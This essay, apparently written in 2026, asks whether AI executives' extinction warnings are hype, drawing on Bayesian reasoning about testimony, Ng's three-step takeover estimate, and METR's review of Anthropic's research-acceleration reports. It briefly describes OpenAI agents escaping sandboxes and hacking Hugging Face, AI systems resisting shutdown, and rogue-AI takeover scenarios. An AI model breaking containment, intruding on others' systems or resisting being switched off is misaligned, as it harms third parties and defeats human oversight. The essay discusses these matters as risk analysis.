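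*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had little exposure to core ideas in AI safety. This may explain why some doubt the risk, but it may also be a result of their doubt, since people who find a subject far-fetched have little reason to study it. More importantly, disagreement among academics is not enough to support the capture charge. If a third of language researchers took the possibility of catastrophe seriously in 2022, they can't have got the idea from the labs' lobbying in 2023. Concern also seems to have spread since. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

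### Warnings from before the labs existed

Amodei was interested in AI risk before he had a stake in any AI company. Alexander links to a 62-page record, dated 27 October 2013, of Amodei, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others discussing the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded and that was warning about superintelligence long before chatbots. At the time, OpenAI did not exist, Anthropic was more than seven years away, and Amodei had no job in the technology industry. The discussion was not a public warning, but it is hard to explain his part in it as an attempt to win a licensing regime for a company he had not yet founded.

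In 2017 Amodei, then an employee at OpenAI, told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he mainly worked on safety and hoped AI developers could be made to cooperate. He also hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that a coalition of labs might eventually coordinate with an international body like NATO. Hedley later told the New Yorker that Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win. This bears on Sacks's accusation that Amodei wants a cartel, because Amodei was pressing for coordination nine years before he asked for an antitrust waiver, and Brockman, who had a keener eye for business, saw no advantage in it.

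Altman has a similar record. In February 2015, ten months before he helped launch OpenAI, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He followed this with a post calling for regulation. At the time, he was running Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups.

Amodei and Altman took the danger seriously when they had no lab to protect. Their early statements refute Ng's version of the charge, that large companies were "creating" the fear of extinction. A milder accusation remains, that they make selective use of a fear they really have, and Karpf makes roughly that accusation against Amodei. Someone can believe in a danger for years and still let profit influence when they mention it and which remedies they propose. Altman's early posts do not explain why he asked for licences in 2023 and opposed government approval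 of new models in 2025.

### People who quit

Other insiders risked money to warn. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, though Alexander reports that this could have cost him $2 million in equity. OpenAI later dropped the condition, after journalists reported on it. Kokotajlo then founded the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that assessed Anthropic's six-week delay. He thinks there is about an 80% chance that AI kills everyone.

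Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic set off the latest round of warnings, probably also gave up millions in equity, according to Alexander. He had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If Coxon is right, the labs have been understating their worries in public, not hyping them.

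Others left the labs without publicly breaking with them. Paul Christiano quit OpenAI in 2021 to start a non-profit that works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. After Coxon resigned, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Geoffrey Irving, who did safety research at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026).

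Ng's point about visibility and speaking fees may be true of some of these people, but it explains Kokotajlo's case poorly, since he was little known when he put $2 million at risk. A bigger problem is that employees who aren't worried have no reason to resign in public, so even a long list of alarmed leavers does not show what the typical employee thinks. Agreements like the one Kokotajlo refused bias the list in the other direction, because they keep some worried leavers quiet.

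### The Center for AI Safety turns on Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety attacked Anthropic, the lab that warns most about extinction, just before the company's public share sale. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", uses "safety branding" to court investors, and has "lobbied for self-serving regulation". It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". A front for the labs would be unlikely to publish such an attack, especially at that time. The Center, which was behind the 2023 statement on extinction, now makes a version of the capture charge itself, and evidently sees no contradiction in thinking that a company exploits a danger and that the danger is real.

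The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls the signatories "a rare coalition", and they are a mixed group. About half of the 92 people named on the site hold or have held university posts. They include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart and three Fields Medal-winning mathematicians. None lists a current job at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, also singled out Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development as "Beff Jezos".

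That breadth makes the list poor evidence about extinction. People could sign whether they thought Anthropic's warnings were nonsense or thought Anthropic was ignoring its own warnings, and Steven Pinker, the first name on the list, has long dismissed fears of an AI takeover. The statement is better evidence that the Center for AI Safety is independent of Anthropic, but the center's independence from the rest of the industry is less clear. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, became an adviser to Elon Musk's xAI in 2023 for a symbolic salary of one dollar, and one of the signatories, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded xAI. The statement would have pleased a competitor of Anthropic, although its introduction says that Anthropic's rivals are racing to build superintelligence too.

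### Shared friends and funders

People with no financial stake in the labs can still get their opinions from the same small circle. Holden Karnofsky also took part in the 2013 discussion with MIRI. He later co-founded Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded OpenAI, the Center for AI Safety and AI Impacts. He married Amodei's sister Daniela, who is now Anthropic's president, and joined Anthropic in 2025. Christiano worked with Amodei at OpenAI and wrote a well-known safety paper with him. Alexander helped Kokotajlo write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI may wipe out humanity. If several of these people say they are worried, that should not count as several independent discoveries of the same danger.

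They also depend on the labs for information. The labs don't release their strongest models, so outsiders often learn what a new model can do from the company that built it. This is less of a problem for incidents with outside victims. When an OpenAI model broke into other companies' systems in July, those companies could have contradicted a false account.

Some of the people who give these warnings are outside the circle. In a 1951 lecture, decades before any of these organisations existed, Alan Turing said that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. Hinton said on a podcast reported by Storyboard18 that he had always thought "the future was far off" and wished he had "thought about safety sooner", which a long-standing member of the circle would not say. Grace's respondents are even harder to dismiss as part of the circle, because most of them are academics who work on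 ordinary problems in machine learning, and few can have had a grant from Open Philanthropy or a job at a frontier lab.

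## Does a suspect motive make the risk less likely?

Even if Altman and Amodei warn of extinction because they profit from it, as their accusers claim, AI could still be dangerous. A surgeon who needs money may recommend an operation that the patient also needs. The surgeon's debts are a good reason to have a second surgeon look at the scan, but they don't show whether the patient needs the operation.

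### When an attack on motive is fair

Logic textbooks warn against two mistakes of this kind. The circumstantial ad hominem is answering a claim by pointing to the interests or situation of the person who made it, as in "Altman sells AI, so AI won't kill anyone." The genetic fallacy is judging a claim true or false by where it came from, as in "The fear of AI comes from science fiction, so it is groundless."

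In the 1940s the writer C. S. Lewis gave the name Bulverism to the common habit of dismissing a claim by explaining why the speaker believes it. In a passage that Worldview Bulletin quotes, its imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver, is five years old when he hears his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies, "Oh you say that because you are a man", and Bulver decides that he need never refute anybody. The father's claim is true whatever his reason for making it. Futility Closet (2023) reprints Lewis's rule, which is to "show that a man is wrong before you start explaining why he is wrong". Lewis gave the example of a man who believes he has a lot of money in the bank, where anyone who suspects wishful thinking has to check the arithmetic first.

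Sometimes a speaker has given no argument to check. Hitchcock's *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* discusses a letter to a Canadian newspaper about the actress Brigitte Bardot, who had called for an end to the seal hunt. The letter writer, who worked for the Fur Council of Canada and so had an interest of his own, listed her convictions for inciting hatred and asked whether she was fit to teach Canadians compassion. Hitchcock still considers the attack relevant, because the press had reported only an appeal from Bardot, with no arguments, and people were listening to her because of who she was.

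The CAIS statement resembles Bardot's appeal. Its one sentence gives no reasons. It is testimony, which counts as evidence because of who gives it, so it is fair to ask what the signatories stand to gain. An argument gives reasons that others can check. If an executive argues that AI systems will resist being switched off because being switched off would stop them from finishing their tasks, a sceptic can download a model and test it, and the executive's shares won't affect the result.

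Walton (2010), in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, makes a similar distinction. A lawyer who shows that a witness has often lied gives the jury a good reason to trust the witness less, but it would be a mistake to reject the testimony outright, whatever other evidence supports it. Walton uses "circumstantial" only for charges of inconsistency, as when a child tells a parent who warns against smoking, "You smoke yourself". Critics make a similar charge against labs that build what they warn about. Walton would ask whether the person can explain the inconsistency. The parent can say that nicotine is addictive, and the labs say that a rival would build the system if they did not. Even if these excuses are poor, the child would be making a serious mistake to conclude that smoking is safe.

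### What a warning is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much a motive takes away from testimony. Say that someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is real and then hears a witness warn about it. The witness is fairly careful. She would warn with probability 0.9 if the risk were real and 0.3 if it were not. The chance that the risk is real, given her warning, is then

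(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.25.

Suppose a risk is real in 100 of 1,000 cases, and someone with a motive to exaggerate would warn of it in 90 of those 100 and in 270 of the other 900. Since 90 of the 360 warnings would be right, a warning should raise the estimate that the risk is real from 10% to 25%.

If the witness now has a company that profits from fear, she would warn with probability 0.9 whether or not the danger is real. She would be right in 90 cases out of 900, or 10%, which is the same as the original estimate. Her warning is therefore not evidence of danger or of safety. The table adds two other kinds of witness.

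| Witness | Chance of warning if the risk is real | Chance of warning if it is not | Estimate after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.3 | 25% |
| Somewhat biased | 0.9 | 0.6 | 14% |
| Warns regardless | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10% |
| Likelier to warn if the risk is unreal | 0.6 | 0.9 | 7% |

Only the last witness, who knows the truth and tends to say the opposite, brings the estimate below 10%. Executives could conceivably behave like this. If they knew their product might kill everyone, they might keep quiet for fear that a government would shut them down, and if they knew it was harmless, they could safely boast about how dangerous it was. But this is hard to believe of Altman and Amodei, who both took the danger seriously before they had labs.

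A second careful witness can raise the estimate from 25% to 50% if she reached her view independently, because she would warn in 81 of the 90 cases where the first witness was right and in 81 of the 270 where the first was wrong. If she only repeats the first witness, the estimate stays at 25%. If she copies half the time and investigates the other half, it rises to about 33%. Many of the people who warn about AI share friends and funders, so their warnings are probably only partly independent. But one witness's suspect motive doesn't make another's testimony less reliable, so someone who ignores Altman completely should still move from 10% to 25% after hearing a warning from a careful academic with no stake in the labs.

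### The accusers' own interests

Most of the prominent accusers also have something to gain from denying the risk. Ng founded AI Fund, which starts and finances AI companies, and such start-ups often build on open-weight models. He also has an opposing interest, because he joined Amazon's board in 2024 and Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors.

LeCun worked for Meta when he first made the charge. He has since founded AMI Labs, a Paris company that builds world models for industry (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). World models are AI systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change, and LeCun thinks AI needs them because language models don't understand the physical world well enough. If language models were about to become superintelligent, AMI Labs would have chosen the wrong approach.

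Andreessen's venture firm led a 2023 funding round for Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, and helps fund the political committee that fights strict AI laws. Sacks is also a venture capitalist, and he has a political interest too, having served an administration that tried to override state AI laws while Anthropic was funding a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Jensen Huang's company would sell fewer chips if the labs slowed down. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reported that Huang put the chance of an AI doomsday at 0%.

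A careful sceptic might have a 90% chance of denying the risk if it is not real and a 30% chance if it is. Her denial would then lower a 10% estimate that the risk is real to about 3.6%. If an equally careful witness had also warned of the risk, the two statements would cancel out and the estimate would stay at 10%. It would also stay at 10% if both had spoken purely out of self-interest. But a reader who ignores the warning because Amodei has shares in Anthropic, and accepts the denial although Huang has shares in Nvidia, will end up at 3.6% without learning anything about AI.

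Some sceptics have no obvious stake. Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer and emeritus professor at Berkeley, now works at a French public research institute. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview with Cerf (2026), he called superintelligence "a science-fiction term" and said that such talk harms technology and young people when it dominates public debate. His scepticism deserves the same weight as the worries of academics who have no stake either.

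Jordan also says that people who resign from the labs are young and naive, enjoy feeling virtuous, and haven't really given up money because they already have their stock options. This explains why they might be wrong but doesn't show that they are. It also doesn't fit Kokotajlo, who risked losing equity he already held.

### Ng's one in ten million

The 10% in these examples was arbitrary. A real starting estimate has to come from arguments about AI, and Ng gave the Senate forum one of these in 2023 along with his list of motives. Ng imagined an AI takeover within the next 100 years and split it into three steps:

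1. One of the world's top AI systems goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity. He put this at less than 0.1%.
2. Other leading AI systems fail to notice or stop it. He put this at less than 1%.
3. The rogue system gains the ability to kill everyone, perhaps through nuclear weapons. He put this at less than 1% as well.

The product of 0.1%, 1% and 1% is one in ten million. At that rate, it would take about a billion years on average for this cause to drive humanity extinct. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and his assumptions debatable, and he asked Congress to fund government agencies to make better estimates.

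The first figure has to cover every top system for a century. If companies release five a year, that makes 500 systems, and the average chance of any one going rogue would have to be below one in 500,000. Ng justified his optimism partly by saying that AI systems already know people want them to obey laws and avoid harm. In July 2026, however, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. LeCun said that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained them (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

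LeCun may be right that better security would have prevented the break-in. But the rogue system in Ng's own example is also doing what somebody asked. Its user tells it to reduce carbon emissions, and it decides that the best way is to get rid of humans. Hacking a website is far less extreme than that, so the incident doesn't establish what the first figure should be. It does show that an AI system can break into another company's computers while pursuing a task, whatever it has learned about the law.

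Multiplying the figures is also valid only if each is the chance of a step given that the earlier steps have happened. The second figure should be the chance that other systems fail to stop a top system that has already gone rogue. Labs train their models in similar ways, so a flaw that makes one go rogue may well be present in the ones that are supposed to raise the alarm. The third should be the chance that a system that has already got past the others can find a way to kill everyone. If each of Ng's three figures is ten times too low, the answer is one in 10,000, a thousand times higher than his.

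An estimate as low as one in ten million also requires great confidence in the reasoning behind it. If there is one chance in a hundred that Ng has misunderstood the problem, and the risk in that case is 1%, that possibility alone adds a risk of one in 10,000. Ng was estimating only one scenario. He discussed engineered diseases separately without putting a number on them, so one in ten million is not his estimate of the total risk from AI.

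These objections do not refute Ng's central complaint that people who warn of extinction should spell out the steps and put numbers on them. The objections also have nothing to do with his investments. Anyone can change Ng's figures and see how the result changes, but readers can do little with Huang's 0% except believe it or not.

Ng has explained why he prefers this kind of argument. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter in his company's newsletter, The Batch, he listed incentives to spread fear, including attracting investors and selling services that help companies comply with new laws. He added that people who get attention for a mild warning may make stronger ones and then feel bound to stay consistent. He also declared his own bias in favour of open source. But he wrote that the motives behind any specific person's actions are "hard to guess", and that arguments about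 substance "ultimately carry the most weight". By that standard, his estimate is a better contribution than his 2026 remarks on Bloomberg TV about the industry's motives.

### Deluded or scheming?

LeCun has been less careful about motives, and his accusations are hard to reconcile. In October 2026 he told Forlini that he thought Amodei was "completely deluded", and he said that followers of effective altruism inside the labs suffer from "paranoia". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, and many of its members worry about AI. Three years earlier LeCun had accused Amodei of attempting regulatory capture. If Amodei is deluded, he believes his own warnings, which he wouldn't need to do if he were scheming. He could be both deluded and scheming if he sincerely fears open-weight models and exaggerates the evidence against them, but then profit would not be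 his reason for warning.

In the same interview LeCun called talk of AI killing everyone "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". If he is right, Serazio and others are wrong to suggest that the labs are frightening people to sell AI. The labs might still be doing it to get regulation, though a campaign that alarms the public and hurts the industry would be a risky way to get it.

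Which version of LeCun's charge is right makes little difference to an estimate of the danger. A deluded person would warn of the risk whether or not it was real, and so would a scheming one, so in either case the estimate stays at 10%. Nor can anyone establish that Amodei is deluded without first showing that the danger is imaginary, so his supposed delusion can't be used as evidence against the danger.

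At an event in Seoul on 12 October, LeCun said that today's AI is not smart enough to control humanity, and that outside mathematics and software it mostly reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated (Park, 2026, in the Korean report *Yann LeCun: "AI Rule over Humanity Is Science Fiction"*). He also argued that AI improves gradually and in many fields, so no system will suddenly appear with the power to dominate people. The first point is about present systems, while most of the warnings are about later ones. The second is stronger, because gradual progress would give people time to notice problems and fix them. But much of AI research consists of mathematics and software, the two fields he made an exception for. If AI speeds up that research, progress could stop being gradual, and whether that is happening is a factual question.

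### Evidence that only the labs hold

Much of the evidence on that question is inside the labs. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI was making its research significantly faster, though it did not believe the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Outsiders could not check that estimate themselves, so they had to trust the company or find someone who had seen the figures.

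METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests frontier models, did see them. It had already reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, and agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but thought the company had not given adequate evidence (METR, 2026). Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a survey of how people used its models, and METR objected to the sample size and the way the survey framed its questions.

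The private version of the August report was less sure than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reported that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. According to Brinsa, the company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a factor above two "plausible". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

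Anthropic's wording made its research sound slower and less alarming, whereas a company that wanted to frighten people would have rounded 1.97 up. The episode is therefore evidence against hype, at least in that report. It isn't a reason to trust the company in general, because a lab may also have an interest in staying below a threshold it has set for itself. Someone who knew only that Anthropic had a motive could not have guessed whether the report would make the research sound more alarming or less.

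METR also made its own estimate from records and interviews that Anthropic provided between August and October. According to Brinsa, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. They attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI, but were very uncertain about that figure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that people inside the labs had been loudly saying similar things for some time, and wondered why so many readers were surprised. Although lab insiders have a stake in the matter, they had been roughly right on this point. That should make them somewhat more credible about the speed of research, but it is much weaker evidence about whether faster research will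 lead to extinction.

Readers cannot check METR's work either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a sensible reason if the danger is real, but it is also what a company would say to protect a commercial lead. Because of the redactions, the public has to take METR's word for much of its argument. METR's word is better evidence than Anthropic's, because METR controlled its methods and conclusions and could say where a redaction mattered. Mowshowitz endorsed a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would at least let legislators see the evidence before they act on it.

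Motive also matters when legislators decide who should write the rules, because a lab that is right about the danger may still favour the remedy that burdens it least or its rivals most, and few legislators can judge every clause of a technical bill. Even someone who shares all of Amodei's fears therefore has good reason to be suspicious of a draft from Anthropic that lets labs pay evaluators who certify themselves. Ng's plan to regulate applications but not models deserves the same suspicion, because it would spare developers whose models his start-ups may use. Such suspicion is a reason to have people without a stake check each proposal line by line, but it is not evidence about how likely AI is to kill everyone.
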